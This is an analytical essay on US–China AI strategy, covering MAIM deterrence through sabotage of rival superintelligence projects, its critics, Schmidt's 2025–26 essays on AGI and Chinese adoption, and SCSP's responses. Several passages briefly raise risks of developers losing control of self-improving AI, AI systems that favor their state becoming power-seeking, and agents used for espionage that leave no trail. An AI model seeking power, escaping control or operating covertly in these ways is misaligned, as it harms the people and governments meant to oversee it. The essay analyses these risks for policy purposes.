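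Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, and threats tied to recursion might push it toward less risky methods. If it ignored the early attacks and refused to negotiate, other governments would know it was determined to race. The threat alone could produce the first two benefits. But a slower or more cautious project would still be going ahead, so these benefits would not fulfill the prediction that its owner will hold back.

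### Whether anyone would dare

The RAND researchers doubted that the threat was believable. Mazarr's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which restates and extends their critique, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many if only a few sites can train the most advanced models, but it would still have to strike the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney pointed to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders could reasonably decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

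Rendall and colleagues also found it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They expected policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they thought that if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

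Hendrycks and Khoja thought attitudes would change as officials came to understand the stakes. They noted that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regarded a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defense, and compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison is weak on the point in dispute, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

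Other critics feared that governments would be too ready to attack. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government studying the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described a state that considers firing missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. The state might make this mistake because the rival has begun hiding its work. These critics and those who claimed that nobody would dare attack can both be right, because a government may ignore a rival's project for years and then, in a crisis, attack on bad information.

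### An illustrative calculation

These doubts affect how large the loss from sabotage must be to deter a superintelligence project. Suppose a country (the builder) is deciding whether to start one. Holding back is worth zero, success brings a gain *G*, and sabotage brings a loss *L*. The probability *p* that a rival disables the project is the chance that the rival detects it, times the chance that it is then willing to attack, times the chance that the attack works. The builder holds back if its expected loss, *pL*, is greater than its expected gain, (1 − *p*)*G*, which means that *L* must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *G*.

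These numbers are invented for illustration. If the probabilities of detection, willingness to sabotage and successful sabotage are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, their product *p* is 0.28, and to deter the project, the loss from sabotage must be more than about 2.6 times the gain from completing it. If willingness rises to 0.9, *p* rises to about 0.50, and the loss only needs to be about as large as the gain.

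Mistaken attacks make deterrence harder because holding back no longer guarantees the builder's safety. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking the builder's ordinary data centers even when the builder holds back, causing the same loss *L*, the required ratio becomes (1 − *p*)/(*p* − 0.1).

| Illustrative case | Chance that a rival disables the project | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
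|---|---|---|
| Willingness 0.5 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| Willingness 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Willingness 0.5, with a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack | 0.28 | 4.0 |

These ratios are hard to meet if the builder expects to gain a strategic monopoly, because that gain would far outweigh the loss of a few data centers. If the loss were only a tenth of the gain, *p* would have to be above 0.9, so all three steps would have to be nearly certain. MAIM therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or a threat to do much more than sabotage.

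The model omits several factors. A government's willingness to attack depends on the other terms, rising if it expects to succeed and falling if it fears retaliation. The model also allows only one attempt. If a builder could start again after each attack, three independent attempts at the original odds would give it about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though each failure would add to its costs. Some of the omitted factors strengthen deterrence. Leaders often avoid large risks even when the average result looks good, and "success" may produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, which makes *G* smaller.

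*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses similar arithmetic for a nuclear first strike. A state would need a larger gain to justify striking if retaliation would be more destructive or more certain. In an AGI race, according to the paper, this restraint disappears because whoever controls the first AGI dominates its rivals completely, leaving them no credible second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered such comparisons by noting that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. That is true, but it leaves no margin for error, because rivals that miss the project once may have no way to respond afterward.

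### When holding back is not free

The calculation also assumes that the builder loses nothing by holding back. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway will reject that assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum addressed this problem in *Against racing to AGI*, first posted in July 2025, disputing that a powerful state serves its own interests by speeding up AI development to reach AGI first.

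Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made much of the same case as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Both groups warned that racing makes loss of control and preventive war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. A test that shows a model is dangerous has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

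They were less sure that the winner would dominate. A country might need a very large lead to gain a monopoly, and rivals can steal models or catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* treated sabotage as the likely response to a race. They agreed that sabotage was a real possibility, but saw it as one more reason to doubt that racing was worthwhile.

They expressed the argument as payoffs to one country. They warned that only the order of the numbers matters.

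| Outcome | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after the paper's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| This country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Under the supporters' payoffs, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the corrected payoffs, a country should race only if its rival does, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Each country then needs confidence that the other will hold back, and an American race could destroy that confidence and provoke China to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and calculates how large the downsides must be before each combination of choices serves their interests.

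Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that deterrence would last. They argued that MAIM can work without escalation only if the main governments already believe in it, and that there may always be an official who is unaware of it. Algorithms and hardware would meanwhile keep improving. The two also worried that a long standoff would encourage states to build AI systems that favor their own side and police its rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

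They did not reject deterrence outright. It might allow more time for safety research and negotiation, and since a race, like deterrence, raises the risk of nuclear war, they could not say which of the two was more dangerous. They recommended international cooperation with verification and enforcement, and left open whether governments should pursue deterrence as well. Schmidt and his co-authors wanted a similar outcome, but expected the threat of sabotage to lead states to negotiate.

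### Which claims survive

*Superintelligence Strategy* said that MAIM already described the AI superpowers' situation. It was right that large AI projects in 2025 were vulnerable to spies, hackers and missiles, and none of the critics showed otherwise. But a standoff also requires rivals who are prepared to attack and builders who believe those rivals would do it.

The most serious doubts are about whether states would be willing to carry out sabotage. Mazarr observed that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports on official Chinese views described a gradual contest in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model. He expected superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one country could seize control. If it does, rivals may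 never have a good enough reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion could suddenly turn a small lead into a large one. That supports a forecast about a future crisis, but it does not describe how either government was thinking in 2025.

Delaney estimated the forecast's probability in three steps. He saw a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he saw a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but a default outcome should be more likely than that.

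The point about delay only partly weakens the prediction. Rivals may sabotage a project even if they can only slow it down, but the builder then has less reason to give up. The prediction is also weaker if rivals fail to detect some projects, because they cannot sabotage a project they don't know about.

False alarms, vague limits and the danger of escalation are mainly reasons to doubt that a standoff would be stable. They don't show that states will refrain from attacking each other, and a government unsure of its rival's progress may be more likely to attack. Dispersed and hardened computing is also a stronger objection to stability than to the claim about 2025, because most of that change was still to come. Better inspections and clearer communication could reduce some of these problems, so the recommendation is easier to defend than the prediction, though it still depends on governments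 agreeing to stay vulnerable.

Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project for AGI is weaker if Beijing would probably not sabotage one, but it still holds because the project could provoke China into racing and its developers could lose control of what they built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached much the same conclusion about racing without assuming that deterrence would work.

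## May to December 2025: Schmidt's warnings against the fixation on AGI

In March 2025 Schmidt had opposed an American push for superintelligence because it might succeed, or might provoke an attack before it did. He gave a different reason for caution in *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, a New York Times essay published on August 19 and written with Selina Xu, a researcher on China and AI policy. They wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive. They thought that pursuing it was distracting Americans from what AI could already do, and that China was making better use of the technology. Like the March paper, the essay states Schmidt's position, not SCSP's.

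### The May essay on Chinese technology

Schmidt and Xu had begun to make this case in the spring in an earlier Times essay, *DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead*, which the Hoover Institution lists under May 5, 2025. It contrasts two visits to China. When Schmidt and Kissinger met the country's top leaders in July 2023, the leaders did not seem to grasp the power of AI. Xu went back 19 months later and found people talking about DeepSeek over dinner and drones delivering food ordered through apps.

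In *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*, DT Next's syndicated version of the essay, Schmidt and Xu placed China "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, notably at the frontier of AI, though later in the essay they wrote that Chinese models were very close behind American ones. Either way, Schmidt had changed his mind since 2024, when he told Gardels that China was about two years behind. Their main evidence was DeepSeek's March update to V3, which was by some benchmarks the best non-reasoning model. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, were the strongest systems at the time.

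Schmidt and Xu were still emphasizing the spread of technology in August. They saw history as a series of wins for whoever could "adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest." American companies mostly charged for access to their models, partly because training one cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while Chinese companies let anyone download and modify theirs for free. Schmidt and Xu imagined businesses around the world running on Chinese models, much as teenagers already used TikTok, and wanted the world to choose American algorithms, apps and hardware instead. According to The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?*, they did not think tariffs and export controls would be enough to keep the United States ahead.

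Schmidt and Xu's historical example was the internet. Western dominance of that market helped the American digital economy grow to $2.6 trillion by 2022, more than Canada's entire output. But the United States both developed and adopted the internet early, so the example can't show which mattered more. China's rise is a better example. In *Bitter Truth*, another syndicated version, they write that China went in a dozen years from a "copycat nation" to a maker of world-class products, which suggests that a country can start late and still do very well.

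### The August essay

In the extracts that New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) reprints, Schmidt and Xu called the timing of AGI uncertain and wrote that science "has yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans." They granted that AI already beat the average person at many cognitive tasks and could write code as well as a junior developer.

Schmidt and Xu's main evidence on timing was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society. More than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. Schmidt and Xu also reported a concern that progress from larger models and more data might falter, and said experts had called for computing architectures beyond those behind large language models.

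A researcher could have answered the survey that way and still expected AGI soon, through some new approach. Many members of an academic society have never worked on the largest models. People who have worked on them know more, but their employers profit from high expectations, so neither group is an ideal source. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the respondents' doubts about current methods carry less weight now than they did in August 2025.

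The pair then turned to cost. Technology companies were building data centers that could cost more than $100 billion, and some, like Meta, were offering researchers signing bonuses of more than $100 million. Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected training a leading model to cost $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years.

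These sums show how expensive the race had become, but not that it was taking money from anything else. Investors who paid for a data center in the hope of AGI would not necessarily have paid for hospital software. The complaint is stronger when applied to engineers and managers, since a company can assign the same people to a larger model or to a product for schools.

Schmidt and Xu wrote that Chinese companies were putting AI into the WeChat app, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. Villages held competitions in which farmers improved AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark had become China's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it could help with medical diagnosis. In 2024 the government started the AI+ initiative to spread AI across the economy and raise productivity.

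They thought this explained why the Chinese public was more optimistic about AI, and described grandparents and children gasping at the exhibits at an AI conference. Families who choose to spend a day at an AI conference are not typical, and optimism may be the cause rather than the effect, since people who already trust a technology adopt it sooner.

Schmidt and Xu wanted American companies to change their emphasis. They argued that carefully refining existing models could deliver many of the benefits people expected from AGI in science, education and health care, and that using those models would start "a flywheel of more public enthusiasm." In 2023, Schmidt and SCSP had both described self-reinforcing progress in which each technological advance made the next one easier. In August 2025, Schmidt and Xu saw public support as the missing element. They asked companies to make sure that uses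 of AI advanced along with the frontier, but did not ask anyone to stop working on it.

Schmidt (2025) was more specific about policy in December, when he wrote *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* on his own for TIME. He wanted companies to train their workers and make powerful models accessible to small and midsize businesses. He also wanted government, industry and research institutions to work together to regain American leadership in open-source AI, and the country to fix the energy shortages that limited its computing power.

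### Whether the March and August warnings are compatible

The two views are compatible. An all-out race to AGI wastes money and talent if current methods stall, and raises the risk of losing control of the AGI or being attacked if they work, so Schmidt can oppose the race without knowing which will happen. His argument in March was about what rivals would do if one country came close to superintelligence, and doubts about when that might happen don't weaken it.

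But the two warnings call for different priorities. If superintelligence is three years away, governments should be arranging inspections, and the number of hospitals using today's models matters much less. If it is thirty years away, most of the inspections can wait. Anyone who holds both views needs to estimate how likely each timeline is, but the August essay says only that the timing is uncertain.

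Schmidt's account of China is harder to reconcile with deterrence. MAIM depends on Beijing taking an American superintelligence project seriously enough to sabotage it, but the August essay describes China as "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans." The two accounts don't contradict each other, since a government can fear a weapon it isn't trying to build. Still, the August essay is closer to Mazarr's view that Beijing saw a gradual contest over applications than to the March paper's claim that MAIM already described the strategic picture.

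It also removes the usual reason for racing. Under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed, a country should race only if its rival does. If Schmidt and Xu were right, China was not making a determined push for AGI that the United States had to beat, unless an American push provoked one.

In January SCSP had told the incoming administration nearly the opposite, that China was ahead in national ambition to build AGI. The evidence for both claims was thin. Schmidt and Xu relied on commercial examples and the AI+ initiative. The initiative shows that Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals, but Beijing could want AGI as well.

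### Schmidt's own forecasts

A month before the August essay, Schmidt sounded much surer about what was coming. In *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, Smith (2025) reported on a podcast and a LinkedIn post of July 17. Schmidt called it reasonable to predict "specialized AI savants in every field within five years." He admitted that nobody knew what superintelligence would bring, "but we know that it is coming fast."

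The August essay is consistent with Schmidt's remark about savants, because a system can be brilliant at chemistry without being general, but it is harder to reconcile with his remark about superintelligence. In the same post, he defined superintelligence as intelligence beyond the sum of all humans, which is a higher bar than the usual definition and far higher than AGI. If superintelligence in that sense was coming fast, AGI should have been coming even faster, yet in August he called AGI's timing uncertain. The most likely explanation is that he was speaking loosely in July, but readers of the two statements would still come away with different ideas of how urgent the matter was.

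Schmidt also said in July that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips". He expected the United States to need another 92 gigawatts for AI, the output of about 92 nuclear power stations, when the country had built only two in the previous 30 years. A month later he and Xu criticized the industry for trying to "build at all cost". Putting AI in every clinic and small business would also take a lot of power, because the models would be running for hundreds of millions of people. But the 92 gigawatts were for the whole "AI revolution", including the giant training sites, so in July Schmidt was asking the country to power a building boom that he would soon describe as a fixation.

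Schmidt was more careful when he compared his own expectations with those of the AI companies. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) describes his July 9 talk at the RAISE Summit in Paris, where he said he tells governments that they are not prepared and "better get organized" for both the good and the bad. According to the organizers' summary, *Eric Schmidt*, many AI developers expected the world to change in about three years, while he expected it to take about six. At Harvard that December, The Sociable reported, he said that people in San Francisco expected recursive self-improvement within two years. His own estimate was four, which he still called "really soon."

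| Date in 2025 | What Schmidt said others expected | What he said himself |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | The world transformed in about 3 years | About 6 years |
| July 17 | | AI savants in every field within 5 years; superintelligence "coming fast" |
| August 19 | AGI just around the corner | Timing uncertain |
| December, at Harvard | Recursive self-improvement in 2 years | 4 years |
| December 11 | Superintelligence in 2 to 5 years | A consensus need not be true |

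In Paris and at Harvard, Schmidt doubled the insiders' estimates. Doubling discounts their enthusiasm, but no independent evidence supports it. The two estimates also refer to different events. Even doubled, they fall in mid-2031 and at the end of 2029. The spread of existing AI could matter a great deal within four or six years, but governments would need to start on inspections at once. On these estimates, it makes sense to hold both the March view and the August one.

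### The San Francisco Consensus

The last line of the table comes from *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay published on December 11, 2025, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). The collection covers the economics of AI that could transform society as the Industrial Revolution did. Schmidt attributed three beliefs to most of the people leading AI development, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a former IBM executive who blogs about technology, quotes his account at length. They believe ever-larger models can keep driving rapid progress. They expect the AI revolution sooner than they used to, and many see superintelligence "emerging within two to five years." They also expect unprecedented benefits for humanity.

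In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt described these beliefs without endorsing them. He compared them with the Keynesian consensus after the Second World War and the free-market Washington Consensus, each of which mixed observable truth with ideology. He recalled that many people in Silicon Valley had been too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s, before disinformation and harm to mental health became apparent. He noted that some leading researchers doubted that large language models could lead to AGI at all. Europeans tended to be more skeptical, and China, as he had written elsewhere, was less absorbed by AGI and more interested in practical uses.

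So far this repeats the August argument in a more academic form. But Schmidt also took seriously the possibility that the consensus was right, in which case the next few years would be decisive because AI systems might begin to improve themselves. He also listed AI's implications for deterrence among the questions on which experts still disagreed, although he had coauthored a paper nine months earlier that gave a definite answer.

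The TIME essay, published the same day, had a different emphasis. Schmidt wrote that AGI could shift the global balance of power, and that the United States could stay ahead in 2026 only if it competed "on all fronts," including by consolidating its advantage in frontier AI. He saw the greatest risk as "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era."

He had said much the same in remarks that R&D World reported. Americans had "better also be competing with the Chinese in day-to-day stuff," he said, giving consumer apps and robots as examples. He worried, too, that China was offering open models while American companies mostly kept theirs closed. As the word "also" indicates, Schmidt wanted adoption added to the pursuit of AGI, and the August headline about obsession suggests a sharper break than he made.

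The advice to compete on all fronts suits a country with ample resources, but by Schmidt's own account the United States was short of electricity. He did not say whether additional power should go to training larger models or to running existing ones for more people. Someone who thinks AGI is a distraction and someone who thinks it is imminent would disagree about that choice.

### Whether adoption depends on the frontier

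Some readers thought Schmidt and Xu had not gone far enough. The blogger at New Savanna ended his extracts with "Amen" and added that overcommitment to machine learning was taking resources from other lines of research. The Wall Street Journal's *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), also contrasted American spending on AGI with a different Chinese approach. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* argued that Schmidt may be the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century, but that the story tying AI to American power was now crumbling.

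The best argument against the August essay is that people adopt AI when it becomes good enough to be worth using. On this view, frontier research is the main cause of adoption. A hospital has little use for a model that misreads one scan in ten, and training its staff won't change that. If the next generation of models makes far fewer mistakes, the hospital will buy one without any national campaign.

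Schmidt and Xu's own writing supports this with two cases in which better AI came first and wider use followed. In May they described a country whose mood had changed within 19 months, with everyone now talking about DeepSeek, a strong new model. In 2026 they wrote that companies had been trying to build autonomous robots since the 1970s but could only program them for fixed tasks until generative AI let them perceive their surroundings and cope with new situations.

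DeepSeek's models were slightly less capable than the best in the world, but they were free to download. This suggests that nobody wants a model below a certain quality, and that above that quality, price and ease of use decide who adopts it. The threshold depends on the job. Models may have been good enough years ago to help a shop with its emails, but still not be good enough to help a surgeon. Frontier research makes models good enough for more jobs, and how much anyone gains from that depends on adoption.

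In his TIME essay, Schmidt cited a poll by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American workers. For a rough sense of how adoption and model quality trade off, suppose that a country's gain per worker is the share of workers who use AI multiplied by the average gain to each user. To match China, each American user would have to gain about 1.6 times as much as each Chinese user (60 divided by 37). If better models also raised the American share to 50 percent, the required ratio would fall to 1.2. A lead at the frontier can therefore help both by making AI more valuable to each user and by attracting more users.

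The poll supports only a modest conclusion, because employees reported their own habits and someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. China's official target of 90 percent AI integration across key sectors by 2030 is even weaker evidence, because it is what the government hopes to achieve.

### The claim about China in 2026

Schmidt and Xu returned to the subject in March 2026 with *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, which argued that China was pulling ahead in AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots and drones. In 2025 China had accounted for more than 80 percent of humanoid robot installations worldwide and over half of industrial robots. It also had about 70 percent of the market for lidar, the laser sensors that machines use to detect their surroundings. One Chinese company was selling a humanoid robot for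 the home for as little as $1,400. Schmidt and Xu expected China's lead to grow, because the country that puts more robots to work collects more data for improving them.

They acknowledged weaknesses in this case. China had more than 150 humanoid robot start-ups, which they took as a sign of waste, and it still bought some high-end parts abroad. Many of the robots could not reliably do skilled human work. The installation figures may therefore overstate how useful the robots are, especially since several Chinese cities have opened sites where humanoids practice in mock shops and homes to produce training data. Industrial robots are better evidence because factories buy them to do a job.

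The pair's recommendations were also more concrete than in August. They wanted the United States to rebuild its supply chain with allies, support open-source models and start by deploying American robots in factories. They suggested that American companies might regain manufacturing skills through joint ventures with Chinese ones, an unusual proposal from Schmidt, who had spent years warning about dependence on China.

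Later reporting supports part of Schmidt and Xu's May 2025 argument, that free Chinese models appeal to users abroad. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models were spreading among start-ups, universities and mid-sized companies around the world because they were cheap and easy to obtain. An AI engineer in China earned about $57,000 a year, far less than in the United States, and China was training one and a half to two times as many people with doctorates relevant to AI. These facts are little evidence of how productively people in China use AI.

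It is less clear whether China had really chosen adoption over AGI. Schmidt and Xu read its emphasis on practical uses as a strategy, and it may be one, but a shortage of chips would produce much the same behavior. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that American data centers were reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. If everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, he wrote, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage." A country at such a disadvantage has good reason to compete on something else, whatever its leaders think of AGI. The two explanations could be told apart only if Chinese developers obtained many more advanced chips and had to choose how to use them.

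## March 2025 to 2026: whether the organization followed its chair

SCSP did not take up Schmidt's theory of deterrence. It responded twice to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. Neither response mentions MAIM, and neither repeats or withdraws SCSP's January request for Manhattan-style programs. One calls achieving AGI a necessary national goal. SCSP and Schmidt agreed that the United States should spread existing AI faster, but SCSP had leaned that way since 2023, so it was not following him.

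### What SCSP praised in the AI Action Plan

The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. In a press release on July 23, SCSP (2025) welcomed it as broadly in line with its long-held vision. Bajraktari called it "a critical component for winning the techno-economic competition of the 21st century."

Soon afterward, in a newsletter titled *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari quoted SCSP's earlier advice that the plan should culminate in "prosperous and secure artificial general intelligence" and added, "That objective is not aspirational, it is necessary." SCSP had therefore kept the goal it set in January, although Schmidt, its chair, had since warned that an open bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage.

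SCSP had changed its emphasis on how to get there. In January it wanted the government to run or fund several programs dedicated to acquiring AGI. In July Bajraktari praised measures that would help companies build, such as opening federal land to data centers, speeding up permits and training workers. He cited SCSP's memos on future technology and on talent, but not the one on AGI. SCSP may have lost interest in the AGI programs, but Bajraktari was mainly pointing out where the White House had done what SCSP wanted, so he had little reason to mention a request it had not granted.

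Even without the moonshots, the July position only partly meets Schmidt's objection. A government that leaves AGI to private companies declares a bid for dominance less openly than one that puts a general in charge. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that corporate projects to build superintelligence were already dangerous. Officials in Beijing would also still see Washington removing obstacles to the data centers while an influential think tank said their purpose was AGI.

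Bajraktari paid more attention to safety than SCSP had in January, when its AGI memo proposed no research on controlling American systems. He described the plan's investment in AI robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and control, and its provisions for testing models and responding to incidents. But these were the White House's ideas, and he presented them as part of a secure supply of AI for the government. He did not suggest that poor test results should delay a more capable model.

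He also supported lighter regulation. The plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI developers with liability, and he said this matched SCSP's advice to concentrate oversight on high-consequence uses. The match is loose, because SCSP's 2023 framework gave regulators a method for deciding which uses deserved scrutiny, whereas dropping an investigation because it burdens a developer could end scrutiny of a harmful use as easily as a trivial one.

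### Security that works against MAIM

Some of the measures Bajraktari praised would make MAIM harder to sustain. The plan called for new technical standards for high-security data centers, to protect sensitive government AI from insiders and foreign states. But MAIM depends on insiders and hackers to disable a project without missiles.

The conflict is limited as long as the protection covers only computers that run finished models for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A rival has less reason to attack those than a site where AI systems are designing their successors. But the companies that train the most advanced models also sell to the government, and standards written for data centers that run models could easily spread to those that develop them. Neither Bajraktari nor SCSP's press release addressed how a rival might interpret the extra security.

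SCSP and Schmidt favored a similar tool for controlling chips, but for different reasons. Bajraktari backed the plan's use of location verification to find out where advanced chips end up. *Superintelligence Strategy* had proposed chips that report their location, mainly to keep them from terrorists and pariah states. Bajraktari wanted controls that would "prevent our rivals from gaining any technology advantage", and those rivals plainly include China.

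In the newsletter's section on diplomacy, Bajraktari wanted the United States to sell its allies complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, and to lead a coalition against Chinese influence in the bodies that set technical standards. He proposed no talks with Beijing about dangerous AI projects. Schmidt had wanted such talks since at least 2024, and MAIM relies on them to keep a limited act of sabotage from turning into a war.

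### A decision tree for Chinese developers

In November 2025 SCSP published two exercises that put people in the position of decision-makers. In the first, *America's Tech Future Is Not a Game*, listed on November 13 (SCSP, 2025), David Lin and Nyah Stewart of SCSP drew lessons from a game they had organized with Lux Capital, a venture capital firm. The second came five days later and was open to anyone with a web browser.

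In SCSP's *Developer's Dilemma*, the player is a Chinese AI developer who has to find data and talent, acquire hardware and software, expand the business and market the product. Some choices involve trading price against performance or money against time. In others, the player has to weigh a commercial opportunity against political limits in China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also contains a decision tree, and comparing it with SCSP's shows how differently the organization and its chair were approaching China. The March paper's tree traces how governments' choices could lead to war or human extinction. SCSP's tree traces the choices of a company dealing with expensive chips, scarce staff and official censors.

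SCSP explained this focus in *Inside the Political and Technical Traps Facing China's AI Developers*, the article that introduced the tree. It argued that the main axis of the technology competition had shifted and that, although government strategy remained vital, the technical and business choices developers make every day increasingly determined the outcome.

The exercise gives a better account of China than SCSP's January memo, which described the Chinese Communist Party's ecosystem as better organized than the American one to pursue AGI, in ambition, adoption and infrastructure. In the exercise, a developer has to work around shortages and political limits rather than simply carry out a national plan. This is also closer to Schmidt and Xu's August picture of Chinese companies competing for customers, though SCSP's player is still trying to build a frontier system. The exercise does not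 commit SCSP to any policy on deterrence or on the pace of American development.

SCSP continued to compare the United States and China in technology, as it had since 2022. It introduced a Tech Scorecard in early 2026, and by October it promised on its home page to track the competition between the two countries across "critical technology battlegrounds." Such comparisons can help an official decide where to spend money, but an official trying to maintain MAIM would need different information, such as how much of a rival's AI research runs without people and whether anyone could interrupt it.

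### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a different program from the one SCSP had requested. It combines AI with large federal datasets to speed up scientific research. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, the order describes the race for dominance in AI as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project."

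The mission's projects are more ordinary. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026), an agriculture official hopes AI will find useful traits in the government's plant collections and help breed better crops. The Department of War planned to apply AI, quantum computing and biotechnology to decades of military data.

This resembles an idea from SCSP's 2023 report, a platform at a national laboratory that would use a language model to speed up research. It has much less in common with the moonshots of January 2025, which were supposed to acquire AGI itself. The $5 billion figure also suggests a limited aim, since Schmidt and Xu wrote that a single data center could cost more than $100 billion.

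SCSP gave the Genesis Mission friendly attention. Its podcast interviewed Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge of the mission, and a newsletter that spring was titled *The Genesis Mission, AI-Driven Science, & America's Race to Innovate*. SCSP had obvious reasons to like the program, though the interview doesn't show that it endorsed every part. The program may also have made asking for another one less appealing.

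The March paper gives little reason to object to Genesis as long as it remains a science program, since using AI to study crops does not threaten Beijing's nuclear deterrent. Genesis would become dangerous if the same computers and datasets began to support automated AI research. The comparison with the Manhattan Project would then make it harder for Washington to persuade anyone that the work was harmless.

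### Self-improving AI and the question of slowing down

SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026), an index of its newsletters and podcasts from January to July, lists more than 90 titles. At least a dozen mention Taiwan, but none mentions AGI, superintelligence, MAIM or a pause in AI development. Titles are weak evidence of content, but if SCSP had made deterrence of AI projects a priority, at least one title would probably have mentioned it.

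In February SCSP featured a framework from OpenAI for AI and international security, probably the paper OpenAI published on February 6. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with senior national security leaders and examined how AI could strengthen or weaken a state's resources, its understanding of events and its ability to deter enemies. A state might, for example, use AI-improved weapons to deter an attack. MAIM instead concerns using threats to stop a rival from building an AI system. Featuring another organization's work also does not show what SCSP itself believed about deterrence.

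SCSP came closest to Schmidt's concerns in a newsletter on agents that summer, *Agentic AI: The Governance Race We Must Not Lose*. NewsUSA's syndicated feature *The Battle to Govern Agentic AI* (July 28, 2026) quoted SCSP's experts as saying, "AI is beginning to help build better AI." Bajraktari warned that if this became a self-accelerating loop, capabilities would advance far faster than currently projected.

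This would be a step toward the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought no country should start alone. In the passages NewsUSA chose, Bajraktari worried mainly about other people's agents. He described one that could find weaknesses, move through bureaucracies and leave no clear trail back to its owner. According to the feature, adversaries will deploy agents where governance is weakest and could use them for coercion, espionage and influence.

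These dangers are real, and better rules could reduce some of them. But the United States could race to govern AI before an adversary exploits the gaps and still make its own AI more capable as fast as possible. Someone worried about the loop itself would also have to ask whether American developers should let it run. Schmidt had raised that question in 2024 when he talked about unplugging self-improving systems.

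Washington was moving toward tighter control of the most advanced models at about the same time. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, traced the change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* reports that a June 2 executive order created a classified process for measuring what models can do, and argues that "an ad hoc licensing regime" was replacing companies' freedom to train, test and release models.

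That trend strained SCSP's 2023 preference for regulating high-consequence uses rather than powerful models. In the summer of 2026, SCSP published newsletters titled *Frontier AI, Smart Regulation, & Keeping America Number One* and *Don't Break the Engine of American Innovation*. In the first title, SCSP accepts regulation in principle. Both titles link regulation to American leadership, but neither states a policy on testing or licensing models.

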